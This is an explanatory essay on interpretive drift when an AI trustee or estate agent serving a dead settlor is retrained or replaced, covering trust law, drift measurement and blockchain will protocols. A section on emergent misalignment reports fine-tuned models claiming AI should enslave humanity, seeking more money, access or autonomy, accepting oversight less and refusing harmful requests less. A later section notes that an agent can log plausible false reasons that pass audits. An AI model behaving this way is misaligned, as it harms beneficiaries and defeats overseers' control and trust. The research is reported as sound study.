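# Interpretive drift when a dead principal's AI agent is retrained or replaced

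## What an estate agent is and how its reading of a mandate can change

An estate agent is an AI system that continues to carry out a person's written instructions after that person has died. The dead person is its principal, the one it acts for. The instructions are its mandate, which can be a will, a trust deed, or a signed set of directions to the agent. A mandate may have to last for decades, but AI companies replace their models far more often, and a new model may read the same sentence differently from the model before it. This is called interpretive drift, a lasting change in how an agent reads a mandate when the text and the facts of the case are the same.

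Suppose a grandmother leaves money in trust, with a clause that lets the agent pay a grandchild's "reasonable costs of education and of getting established in life". Over the years the grandchild asks the agent to pay for a coding course, the deposit on a flat, and a year of travel.

The coding course looks easy to justify, though the scope of "education" is not settled in trust law. *Discretionary Distribution Standards*, a guide for Colorado lawyers by Warnick, Cooper and Schroer (2010), reports American definitions ranging from a minor's schooling to a beneficiary's lifelong studies, and advises writing a definition into the trust. The flat depends on the second half of the clause, which resembles an old phrase of English law. English trustees have a statutory power to pay out capital for a beneficiary's "advancement", which *Absolute entitlement*, a page in the internal manual of the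 UK tax authority, HMRC, describes as a step towards establishing the beneficiary in life. Its examples are education, training and setting up in business, and it does not mention a home. However, a barristers' note on the same power by PHB lists buying a first home alongside professional education and start-up money. The case for travel is the weakest. The English statute covers "advancement or benefit", and in *In Re Pilkington’s Will Trusts; Pilkington v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1962) the House of Lords took the whole phrase to include any use of money that improves the beneficiary's material situation. But the grandmother's clause lacks the word "benefit", and only on a generous view does a year abroad improve anyone's material situation.

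So a careful human trustee or two AI models could defend either answer about the flat, and perhaps about the travel too.

### Why the agent needs a person or a company behind it

A living person can tell an agent what to do, but death legally ends that arrangement. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Under section 3.07, the death of an individual principal terminates the agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of it. NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute that a national conference of lawyers drafted for the American states, covers the document by which one person authorises another to manage property. Under section 110, a power of attorney terminates when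 the principal dies. Utah has enacted this provision in the Utah Code's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2024). California's version, *Probate Code section 4152*, makes an exception only for specific acts that a statute permits after the death.

The exceptions are too narrow for an estate agent. Under section 110(d) of the model act, someone who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of the death still binds the principal's successors. If software pays for the coding course on the morning after the grandmother dies, before anyone has heard the news, the payment may well stand. This exception covers only a few days. A power given as security, such as a lender's power to sell pledged collateral, can also outlive its creator under section 3.13 of the Restatement, if the duty it secures survives the death. But such a power exists to protect a claim against the principal,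 not to carry out the principal's general wishes.

The software is also probably not an agent in the legal sense. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the Restatement's comment that computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt adds that the words "at present" allow for this to change, and that legal scholars are divided. For now, the user has to be somebody with legal standing. That may be an executor, who settles an estate under a will, a trustee, who holds property for others under a deed, or a company in either role. (The next section considers whether an AI could itself be a trustee.) A lawyer would therefore object to calling the grandmother a "principal" after her death, but the word is a convenient way to distinguish the person whose wishes the system is supposed to carry out from the executor who switches it on.

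### What goes into a decision

Five things determine the agent's answer to a request. The first is the mandate. The second is the request itself, together with the relevant facts, such as the price of the flat, the size of the fund and what the grandchild has already received. The third is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to any text. The provider, the company that trains and serves the model, changes the weights when it replaces the model or fine-tunes it, which means training it further on chosen data. The fourth is the standing instructions, settings and tools added by the operator, who builds and runs the agent on top of the model. The fifth is the agent's stored memory, which may include summaries of earlier decisions and letters from the family.

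The agent's reading of the mandate can change through its model, its operator's instructions or its memory. A new model may take "established in life" to mean having a career. After a complaint about another client's estate, the operator may instruct the agent to be cautious with large capital payments, which makes deposits on flats harder to get even though the model's weights are the same. Or the memory may fill up with notes on refusals, which the model then treats as a pattern to continue.

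Memory needs some care because it can hold facts as well as readings of the mandate. A note that "deposits do not count as establishment" is a reading. A record that the grandchild received £10,000 last spring is a fact about the case, and should be treated as part of the request wherever the operator stores it.

### Measuring drift

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an unchanged agent can approve the flat on one run and refuse it on the next. One answer therefore tells little about how the agent reads the clause. What characterises its reading is a probability: how often it would approve this request, under this mandate, if someone ran it many times from the same starting point. Write *p* for that probability. Drift on a given request is then

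*D* = *p*(new) − *p*(old),

where the mandate, the request and the facts are identical on both sides, and only the weights, the operator's instructions and settings, or the memory differ. The differences between repeated answers of an unchanged agent are noise, and *D* has to stand out against them.

How large is the noise? If an agent approves with probability *p*, and a tester runs it in two separate batches of *n* independent runs, the two approval rates will differ by chance. The standard deviation of that difference is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95 times in 100 the difference stays within twice this amount. Suppose that a tester puts the grandchild's three requests to the old agent and the new one, a hundred times each, with these (invented) results:

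| Request | Old agent approves | New agent approves | Change | Standard deviation between batches of the old agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding course | 96% | 97% | +1 point | 2.8 points |
| Deposit on a flat | 70% | 45% | −25 points | 6.5 points |
| Year of travel | 20% | 24% | +4 points | 5.7 points |

For the flat, *p* is 0.70 and *n* is 100, so the formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.42/100), or about 0.065. The 25-point fall is nearly four times that, so chance is a very poor explanation for it. The changes on the course and the travel are smaller than one standard deviation, and the old agent could easily have produced them by chance. The new agent has therefore drifted on the flat, but there is no evidence that it has drifted on the other two.

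If the tester had made only ten runs of each, the standard deviation for the flat would have been about 20 points, and the same fall would have been weak evidence. The grandchild has even less evidence, with one request and one refusal. Nobody can tell from a single answer whether the agent has changed or refused by chance.

*D* is measured for a particular request, not for the agent as a whole, because a new model could become stricter about flats and more lenient about travel without changing its average approval rate. A yes-or-no count also misses changes in amounts. If an agent approves the deposit as often as before but now considers £5,000 reasonable where it used to allow £30,000, the count shows no drift. The tester can detect this change by measuring, for example, how often the agent approves at least £20,000. Differences in reasoning are harder to detect. Two models may both pay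 for the coding course, one because it is education and the other because it leads to a job, and the difference will show only when someone asks for a course in medieval music.

### Changed facts and better readings

A change of answer is adaptation rather than drift when it happens because the facts have changed and the reading of the mandate has not. For example, if the fund has shrunk from £400,000 to £60,000 since the last request, a trustee with the same view of the clause might well refuse a deposit that was "reasonable" before.

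In practice, adaptation and drift occur together, because both the facts and the model change in the years between requests. Running the old agent on the new facts can separate them. Suppose the old agent approved the deposit 70% of the time when the fund was large, and the new agent approves it 30% of the time now that the fund is small. If the old agent would approve 55% of the time given today's figures, then 15 points of the fall are adaptation and 25 are drift. The family can divide the 40-point fall this way only if someone can still run the old agent with its weights, instructions and memory as they were.

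Drift can be an improvement, because *D* measures only the distance between two readings, and the old one may have been wrong. For example, the first model may have overlooked a passage elsewhere in the deed in which the grandmother recalls helping her own children to buy their homes, while a more capable successor connects that passage with the clause. The successor would approve the flat more often, and this drift would make its reading better. Judging whether a reading has improved requires a standard other than *D*. Kolt cites the Restatement's rule for human agents, which is to interpret the principal's words so as to infer reasonably what the principal wants done. By that rule, the right reading is the one closest to what the grandmother meant, whichever model produces it, and comparing the models with each other cannot show which reading that is.

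A better reading can still treat beneficiaries unequally. An older grandchild who asked under the first model got nothing, while a younger cousin who asks under the second gets a deposit, even though the fund and the wording of the mandate are the same.

### What a living principal supplies

While the grandmother is alive, none of this matters very much, because she can object to a payment she dislikes and the agent will do otherwise next time. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the Restatement's comment that a principal's right of control presupposes a lasting capacity to assess the agent's performance, to instruct the agent, and to end the relationship. Death ends all three abilities at once. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) argues that when an AI agent's owner dies, nobody is monitoring the agent to detect drift or correct it, so the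 drift compounds as models are swapped and memory accumulates. That paper is speculative design about blockchain agents that no one can switch off, and it contains no measurements of its own. An estate agent with an executor is in a better position, because the executor can at least read the accounts, but the executor may not recognise a misreading without knowing what the grandmother meant.

Some proposed remedies for AI agents assume a living principal. Kolt discusses training agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, so that they ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous. An estate agent can ask the executor, but the executor will give their own reading of the clause.

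The grandmother could have avoided only some of the trouble by writing a better clause. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why by comparing the task of getting an AI system to do what people want with that of writing contracts for human agents. An ideal, complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. People practically never manage to write one, because they cannot foresee every circumstance, thinking through the foreseeable ones takes time and money, and some conditions cannot be described in a way that a court could check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same limits apply to reward functions, the scoring rules that tell an AI system which outcomes count as good, so errors in them are routine and largely unavoidable. A mandate in plain language is closer to a contract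 than a reward function is, so the argument carries over to it fairly easily. A clause from 1925, before there were electronic computers, could not have listed coding courses. A list of every acceptable expense would run to hundreds of pages and still miss some, so the clause uses the word "reasonable" to cover expenses that nobody can specify in advance.

Some gaps in a mandate are deliberate. Economists have studied contracts whose parties leave a term open because they expect to know more later, and plan either to renegotiate it or to have a third party, such as a court, complete it. The grandmother may have chosen a loose phrase for the same reason. If so, she wanted later readers to use their judgment, and an agent that kept to its first-year understanding of the phrase would be failing her. Because she has died, she cannot renegotiate the phrase, and only someone else can complete it.

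Human agents fill most gaps in their instructions without going to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room and finds a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because law and custom supply an implied term against breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. The implied term also depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would need to be able to consult such outside norms, because a designer can't write them all down, just as nobody can write a complete contract.

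They were writing before the present generation of language models, which have learned much of this common sense from human text and would mostly avoid breaking the vase. For an estate agent, the difficulty is now where that common sense comes from. In the human case, the implied terms come from a source outside both parties, and each can predict roughly what it will supply. An estate agent's sense of what is customary comes largely from its weights, so when the provider replaces them, it also replaces the source of the implied terms, even though the clause stays the same. Custom and courts change too, and a human trustee in 2060 would not read "established in life" quite as the grandmother did. But that change is gradual and leaves a public record of judgments and commentary that people can argue with, whereas a provider can replace an agent's weights overnight.

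The beneficiaries are best placed to notice a change in the agent's reading, but they have an interest in the outcome. The grandchild will protest if a new model turns down the flat, but probably not if it pays for the year of travel.

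## An AI trustee trained on the settlor's records, and what retraining does to it

A short clause leaves out most of what its author thought. One remedy is to give the agent her letters, her habits and her answers to questions as well. Estate lawyers have discussed this since September 2012, when Avi Kestenbaum and two co-authors published *The Virtual Clone Trustee* in the magazine *Trusts & Estates*. They asked readers to imagine a client's clone, who shares the client's values and goals and can live forever, and suggested that technology would soon offer something close to it. *Alternatives to the Virtual Clone Trustee*, Blum's reply, describes the data they had in mind. Lawyers would collect the client's results on personality tests, such as the Rorschach inkblots and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, and observe the client's daily behaviour. Predictive software would then decide as the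 client would have. Blum instead offered ten tips for helping human trustees.

The prediction was the weak part of the plan, because a personality score is little help in deciding whether to pay the deposit on a flat. Language models can learn more directly, from what a person wrote. In May 2025 Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch, partners at the American law firm McGuireWoods, proposed a "settlor-trained" AI trustee in the same magazine (the settlor is the person who sets up a trust, here the principal). In the podcast *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, Murphy (2025) lists emails, texts, social media posts, journals and the settlor's responses to hypothetical scenarios as the training data. The grandmother might answer two hundred invented requests before she dies, one of them for £20,000 towards a flat.

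Murphy describes a range of roles for such a system. In the most cautious, it advises a human trustee, as a living version of the letter of wishes that many settlors leave with the deed. It could also share decisions with human co-trustees, or serve as a trust director or protector, an outsider whom the deed allows to instruct or check the trustee. In the least cautious, it is the main decision-maker, with minimal human oversight. The role determines how much harm interpretive drift can do. A human trustee can ignore bad advice about the flat, but if the system is the main decision-maker, the same answer decides whether the grandchild gets the money.

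The argument for these trustees is that they could preserve knowledge that a deed cannot hold. Murphy points to the Buck and Pulitzer trusts, where others had to guess what a dead donor would have wanted. Annino (2026), who has advised rich families for four decades, writes in *The Fifth Inheritance* that when a founder dies, the family loses context, stories and judgment that legal documents often fail to capture. This seems right, though incomplete. If the grandmother said yes to a deposit in one of her practice answers, that answer is much better evidence of what she meant by "established in life" than anything in a law dictionary.

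### The legal bar and the company that gets round it

Under present law, an AI can't be the trustee. Murphy explains that in most American states only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, can serve. Software is neither, and nobody can sue it or hold it liable. Hull & Hull's *Robo-Executor* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for Ontario, where an estate trustee may have to swear affidavits and answer questions under oath.

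English law adds an obstacle, which Brown describes in *AI and trusteeship* (2025). The Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees delegate some functions to agents, nominees and custodians, but only on the assumption that these are legal persons who can bear responsibility. A trustee may therefore use AI for operational work such as keeping records, but cannot hand over a discretion to it. Brown also argues that AI lacks the judgment for the job, and cites a 1987 case about a company that owned a hotel in Torquay. One person was due 46/80ths of an estate's shares, but those shares would have given that person control of the company, making them worth more than 46/80ths of the total value. The court had the shares sold on the open market instead. This argument is weaker than the legal one, because a current language model can work out that a controlling stake is worth extra, but it has no legal personality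 however well it reasons.

Some lawyers disagree with Brown about how the law should develop. Brown reports that Reyes thinks AI could become an acceptable trustee, assisted by human "protectors". Several American legislatures have instead restricted legal personhood for AI. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to recognise it, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists similar laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Tennessee.

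Murphy and Hirsch get around the bar by having the settlor name a limited liability company as trustee. A human manages the company, and its operating agreement, the contract that governs how it runs, can require the manager to follow the AI's directions. This arrangement relies on a legal mechanism that Bayern (2016) had already described in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, in which an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's output. A loan contract does something similar when it ties the borrower's payments to a published interest rate. The AI needs no legal status of its own, because the duty falls on the human manager.

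The company may be needed even for the lesser role of trust director. Maine Legislature's *Title 18-B, §2102. Definitions* requires a director to be a "person", which the *Maine Revised Statutes* define as an individual or some kind of legal entity. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced, would also stop AI systems from being recognised as managers. But the bill would seem to allow a human manager who follows a model's directions. The structure looks weaker in England, because a company that bound itself to obey the software would give up the discretion that Brown says a trustee must keep.

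Murphy presents the manager as a safeguard against the AI's errors, but a manager who must obey every direction cannot stop them. If the agreement lets the manager refuse when the AI has made a mistake, the manager has to decide what counts as a mistake. That is easy when the AI has invented a bank balance, but hard when it has taken a new view of whether a flat establishes someone in life, which is the kind of change a new model brings.

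### Who chooses the next model

Suppose the company starts work in 2027 with a model trained on the grandmother's letters, and in 2030 the provider withdraws the underlying model. Unless somebody has kept a working copy of the weights, the company needs a replacement. Murphy discusses tax, privacy, ethics and new AI regulation as open issues for these trustees, but not model updates. McGuireWoods's account of the 2025 article lists estate tax, asset protection, fiduciary duty, agency and privacy, and also omits model updates.

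Lawyers who write about chatbots that imitate the dead have come closer to the problem. Forrest (2025), in *When Death Is Not the End*, worries that "model drift" could make such a bot act over time like someone with different values, and asks who is responsible if it keeps learning from new material. Hull & Hull's *"Virtually" Immortal* (2025) asks who maintains the bot and what happens if its platform becomes obsolete. Neither work answers these questions for a trustee.

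If the documents don't specify who chooses the AI's successor, the manager probably does, since running a company includes choosing its software. That gives the manager a power the operating agreement was meant to remove. A manager who dislikes paying for flats cannot overrule the AI, but can test the grandchild's request on three possible successors and license the strictest. Anyone who can amend the operating agreement has a similar power.

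It may be hard to hold anyone responsible afterwards. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* reports that 47 American states authorise directed trusts, in which a director controls some of the trustee's functions. In many of these states, the director need not owe the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in their interest), while the law protects a trustee who follows the director. The deed could at least specify who picks the successor AI, and forbid that person from testing it on a pending request before choosing it.

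### What training on her letters changes

Fine-tuning on the grandmother's records works roughly as follows. The operator turns the records into examples, each with a request and the reply she gave. The model reads a request and assigns a probability to each successive word of her real reply. A loss function measures how badly it did:

*L* = −Σ log *P*(next word of her reply | the request and the words before it).

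If the model gave her word "yes" a probability of 0.2, that word adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.8 it would add only 0.22. The training program then calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and adjusts every weight it is training a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − *η* × (slope of *L* for that weight),

where *η*, the learning rate, is a small number. The program repeats this over all the examples, often more than once, until the model finds her replies likely.

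This procedure makes her replies more probable rather than storing a rule such as "flats count". A great many settings of the weights would do that equally well, but the resulting models can give different answers to requests she never discussed. Say her letters show that she lent a nephew money for a bakery and refused a niece a sports car. One model may learn to pay for things that help people earn a living, and another to pay for things that last. Both match the letters perfectly, but the first is likely to refuse the flat and the second to pay for it.

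The pattern a model extracts from the letters depends largely on what it had already learned, and so on the base model. Retraining after a replacement may therefore produce a model that interprets the letters differently. The operator can't simply copy the old adjustments across, because they are changes to particular numbers in a particular network, and the successor has different numbers and often a different structure. So the operator runs the training again from the new starting point. Even if the new model reproduces every letter as well as the old one did, the two may still disagree about matters the letters don't cover.

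When retraining the AI, the operator may also be tempted to add the AI's own past decisions to the collection. By 2050 it may have made hundreds, and they would look like useful extra examples of how the grandmother decides. A model trained on them alongside her letters would learn partly from its predecessors' misreadings, with no way to tell those from her views.

### Effects on questions outside the training data

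Fine-tuning a model on one topic can also change its behaviour on others, because the same weights help answer all kinds of questions. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. Betley and colleagues published the main experiment in *Nature* in 2026. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how they fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code, with no other instruction, and then asked it questions unrelated to code. Its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as serving an educational purpose.

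Later studies that Kaplan surveys have reproduced the effect, but unevenly. Turner and colleagues produced it with smaller sets of bad medical and financial advice. Dickson trained nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without that training. In the original study, insecure code had little effect on Qwen 2.5 models, but Nghiem and colleagues found that bad medical advice misaligned one of them. Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Giordani argues that the training erodes a model's earlier safety training rather than teaching it anything new, and Kaplan adopts that view.

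Kaplan's own experiment comes closer to the estate's problem, because it applied the same training data to two base models. Llama 3.1 8B answers at once, while Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning first. Kaplan trained both on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. Kaplan then asked them thirty questions, in six wordings each, about whether they would take more money, access or autonomy than their task required. The table shows how much the share of answers in which the model declined to do so changed, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on sound advice.

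| Training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 75% harmful | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| Medical advice, all harmful | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |
| Financial advice, all risky | −6.1 | not reported | −41.2 |

Even which topic did more harm depended on the base model. On Llama, the financial advice changed behaviour more than the medical advice did. On Qwen with reasoning on, it changed behaviour less, and the six-point fall can't be distinguished from noise once Kaplan excludes replies that took no position. But when Kaplan repeated the all-harmful medical training on Qwen from a different random starting point, the fall was 12.4 points, almost the same as before. Rerunning the training on the old base is therefore much safer than rerunning it on a new one, at least for these two small models.

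Both Qwen columns come from the same weights. At 75% harmful advice, the model looked unchanged when it reasoned but very different when it didn't. In a separate run, just 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning cut the fall from about 21 points to 5. An operator who shortens the reasoning to save money on a small trust could therefore expose a change that earlier checks had missed, without altering the model.

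Most of a grandmother's letters are nothing like deliberately harmful advice, and a few spiteful ones about a son-in-law would be a small share of the training data. Even with Qwen's reasoning off, training it on answers of which a quarter were harmful moved it by less than 5 points, too little for Kaplan to separate from noise. Her letters have more in common with the sound medical advice, which did not make either model more self-interested. But after training on that advice, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 points, and Qwen's fell by 31 with reasoning off. An AI trustee needs to be able to refuse, for example when a grandchild asks it to hide a payment from a cousin. Kaplan did not test requests of that sort, so it is plausible but unproven that training on the letters would make a trustee less likely to refuse them.

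### Giving the model the letters as text

The operator could leave the weights unchanged and give the model the letters with each request. The agent can then quote the letter it relies on, and the grandchild can check the quotation. If a letter turns out to be a forgery, the operator can delete it, whereas removing its influence from trained weights means training again. When the provider replaces the model, the successor gets the same letters.

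Kaplan compared putting harmful medical advice in Qwen's context with fine-tuning Qwen on it. In the first test, a hundred harmful exchanges came before each question, written as though Qwen had given the answers. Qwen's self-interest score stayed within one point of its score after a hundred sound exchanges. Fine-tuning on 6,000 harmful answers had moved the same score by 12 points. The comparison isn't fair because fine-tuning used so many more examples, and Qwen had its reasoning on throughout. After the harmful exchanges, however, Qwen often reasoned until it ran out of tokens, and it left 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered, compared with none after the sound ones.

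Giving the agent the settlor's records as text seems less likely than training on them to disturb its behaviour elsewhere, but the agent may also be slower to adopt the views in them. A grandmother's firm and unusual opinions about money might come through more strongly in a trained model. Text does not prevent interpretive drift either, since a successor can read about the bakery and the sports car in a letter and draw a different lesson from them.

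### Testing the retrained trustee

The company needs a way to find out whether a retrained model still decides as the old one did. Kaplan's method of measuring drift is useful because it includes checks on the measurement itself.

One of these is a null test, in which each version of a model answers every question twice and the difference between the two rounds measures the noise. Across 40 versions, the rounds typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two cases, as expected by chance. Kaplan found that the classifier, a second AI model that sorted the answers into categories, accounted for between 2% and 16% of the variability. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models under test, so asking more questions improves precision more than using a better classifier.

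Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that the test would detect four times out of five, which is 2.8 times the standard error. He counted each question as one piece of evidence, however many wordings it had, because answers to six versions of the same question tend to be correlated. Counted this way, Betley and colleagues' original evaluation had only eight pieces of evidence.

A preliminary run showed why the results need to be kept separate by topic. Kaplan tested the all-harmful version of Qwen on seven kinds of behaviour, and the overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise. But self-interest had fallen by about 18 points and acceptance of human oversight by about 16, though the second result was borderline. The overall score hid both changes because it averaged them with five kinds of behaviour that showed no clear change. Kaplan had picked out these two after seeing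 the results, so the main experiment used new questions, and self-interest fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when a tester selects the largest change and measures it again.

The grandchild clause would need its own set of test requests. The tester might write thirty about housing (a deposit, a year's rent, a new roof), thirty about education, thirty about starting a business and thirty about travel, with several wordings of each. Three agents would answer them all twice: the old agent, the new base model trained on the same letters, and the new base model without them. The difference between the two trained agents' answers is the drift. The difference between the new model's answers with and without the letters shows how much training on them changes its decisions. If that gap is close to zero, the "settlor-trained" trustee is deciding more or less as the provider's model would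 for any settlor. If the gap is larger, a fourth agent, trained on a stranger's letters, would show whether it comes from the settlor's opinions or merely from fine-tuning.

Suppose the change in approval rates varies between housing requests with a standard deviation of 20 points. With thirty requests, the standard error is 20/√30, or about 3.7 points, and the smallest change the test would reliably detect is about 10 points. Detecting a change of 5 points would take 120 requests. A 25-point fall like the one for the flat would show up clearly if it extended to housing in general. A change confined to deposits might not show up, and the tester would have to write more requests about deposits to find it.

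Scoring is harder than in Kaplan's experiment, where every question had an answer that no reasonable reviewer would dispute. The question about the flat has no such answer, but the tester can still count approvals and compare amounts. Kaplan argues that the classifier need not be perfect, because its constant biases cancel when it scores both versions. To compare agents decades apart, the tester would need to keep every reply, so that one classifier can score the replies from 2027 and 2050 together.

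The grandmother can provide a better standard while she is alive. The operator can train each model on 150 of her 200 practice answers and hold back the other 50. Those 50 would then test whether a new model agrees with her on requests that weren't in its training data, as well as whether it agrees with its predecessor.

### Control over the living

The main objection to these trustees would remain even if retraining worked perfectly. Murphy himself raises it, asking whether a settlor should control beneficiaries' assets and lives forever, and whether this might stifle the independence of later generations. Annino imagines a family council twenty years from now that asks its AI what grandmother would have done and goes quiet when it answers. Annino thinks the accuracy of the answer then matters less than whether anyone feels free to disagree with it.

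The grandmother's clause said "reasonable", which lets a living trustee weigh a living grandchild's case. An AI trained on her records would judge that case by the opinions she held before she died, though she might have changed her mind about flats if she had lived another twenty years and watched house prices rise. A defender could reply that trusts have always let the dead restrict the living, and that an AI that understood her might even treat a grandchild better than a rigid clause would, since it could approve good things she had failed to list. But her clause was not rigid, because "reasonable" already left the trustee some discretion.

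*Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (Crawford, 2026) more broadly criticizes trust law's move from protecting beneficiaries to serving the settlor's wishes. Crawford is writing about trusts for purposes, including the upkeep of AI companions, and argues that the old requirement of a beneficiary ensured that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. The grandmother's trust has such a person in the grandchild, but the grandchild would have to challenge something the family regards as the grandmother's own voice.

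Interpretive drift makes that deference harder to justify. After two replacements, the answer about the flat may depend more on the base model and whoever selected it than on anything the grandmother wrote. The family might accept a refusal out of respect for her even though a different supplier's model, trained on the same letters, would have approved the payment.

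## The Afterlife Delegation Protocol: a fixed will read by replaceable models

Training a model on the grandmother's letters stores her wishes in weights that the provider will eventually replace. Her wishes could instead be kept outside the model, in a text that nobody can change and that each successive model reads. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, August 2026) describes a design of this kind.

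The design is speculative. Hu and Long wrote it as a draft technical standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite it). They also built a website where people draft a will and watch a simulated agent carry it out. The site doesn't activate these wills, and nobody has built such an agent for someone who has died, so evidence on how replacement affects an agent has to come from other experiments.

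Under the protocol, the principal signs a "core will", which she can revise as often as she likes while she is alive. After she dies, witnesses and official records must establish her death, and anyone can challenge the claim for a set period. The text then becomes permanent, and the fund passes to the agent rather than to an heir. The agent's model reads the will and an operational memory, which records what the agent has done. The will never changes and the memory only grows, but the agent may move to a newer model. Hu and Long allow the agent to become more capable, but "it may not become someone else".

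### Memory as a hash chain

The protocol keeps the agent's memory as a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that produces the same string. In a hash chain, each string depends on the new entry and on the string before it:

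state *n* = hash(state *n* − 1, entry *n*).

Suppose entry 12 records that the agent refused to pay for a year of travel, and someone later rewrites it as an approval. The change alters state 12 and therefore every later state, so the history no longer matches the strings on the blockchain.

The rules for the chain come from *ERC-8350*, another draft Ethereum standard, which so far runs on a test network. Its registry accepts an entry only if it is numbered one higher than the last and names the current state as its predecessor. An outsider can therefore detect a missing entry, a return to an earlier state, or two rival histories. The registry holds only hashes, so the family's affairs stay private. But as the proposal states, a valid chain doesn't prove that an entry is true, that anyone still has the document behind the hash, or that the model ran correctly.

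### One request, before and after an upgrade

Once active, the agent repeats a cycle of reading the will, interpreting its obligations, looking at the circumstances, planning, acting and recording what it did. Suppose the grandmother's clause is in the core will, the fund holds £400,000 and earns 4% a year, and the grandchild asks for £15,000 towards the deposit on a flat.

The agent fetches the clause and confirms that its hash matches the text she signed. Its model, A, takes "established in life" to include a first home. The agent then checks the price, earlier payments to the grandchild and the protocol's spending limit, which caps payments at the fund's earnings. The fund earns £16,000 a year, so the payment fits if the agent's computing bills are small. A £20,000 deposit would fail this check however the model read the clause. The agent pays and adds entry 58, with the amount and the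 reason. No money can leave the fund without such an entry, and a sealed part of the computer's processor provides proof of which program ran for each one.

Suppose instead that the request arrives a week later, after the agent has moved to model B. The clause, its hash, the fund and the memory are the same, but model B takes "established in life" to mean having a trade or profession. The agent refuses, and entry 58 records the refusal with a plausible reason. An auditor would find nothing wrong in either case, because the will is authentic, no entry is missing, the permitted program ran, and the spending is within the limit.

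*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) explains why such checks miss the change. Editing an agent's written description of itself alters its instructions, but changing its weights alters "the interpreter of the instruction". In the *ERC-8350* discussion, the proposer said that the chain manages the history of the agent's state, "never the meaning of the state". The registry receives only a hash of the agent's reason, so it would accept an empty or false one.

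The log would still help the grandchild. One contributor to that discussion suggested recording a move to a newer model as a separate memory event. The family could then see that the refusal came just after an upgrade, and would have reason to test the two models against each other.

### Whether the agent becomes someone else

Hu and Long's test of sameness is mostly administrative. The agent remains legitimate as long as it is answerable to the will that set it up. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, show that this kind of continuity is possible. They moved a working agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and finally from one chat service to another. Its identity file, memory and code survived, along with the records of 22 earlier tasks. Zhao and Zhao call this mechanical continuity and say it does not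 establish that the agent behaves as it did before.

The agent's behaviour is what matters to the grandchild. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same persona, memories and rules. The persona described an assistant that treated rules as non-negotiable, and the memories were of three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. Each model then faced 96 test items from twelve regulated fields. Most items added pressure to break a rule, and the model afterwards had to defend its choice against a challenge. They ran every item five times in each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs across the three models.

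| Model | Kept to the rule | Change when rerun | Effect of persona and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.5 points | −0.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +0.2 points | +1.2 points |
| Gemma4-31B | 97.1% | −0.8 points | +5.8 points |

Replacing GLM with Gemma changed the rate of rule-breaking by 3.3 points, more than noise would explain. Gemma and DeepSeek differed by 2.5 points, but that result is less certain because its 95% interval starts at 0.1 and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. They found no clear difference between GLM and DeepSeek, and concluded that some pairs of models preserve an agent's identity. That conclusion is too strong, because two models can break rules equally often without breaking the same ones. A family would need to compare the models' responses to each request.

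Asking the new agent about its intentions would not have revealed the difference. Before each scenario, Kang and colleagues asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and a separate model scored its commitment from 1 to 5. Every answer in every condition scored at least 4. In one condition they also told the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not, and that it should return to them if it noticed any drift. This made no significant difference for any model. The instruction did not include any information about how another model had decided, so the agent had little to return to. A sentence in the will forbidding the agent to become someone else would have the same weakness.

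The rules in these scenarios were clear and each item had a correct answer, so the experiment measured whether an agent obeys under pressure, not how it interprets a vague phrase. Models have more room to disagree about "established in life", so the drift there could well be larger than three points, but these results can't show that.

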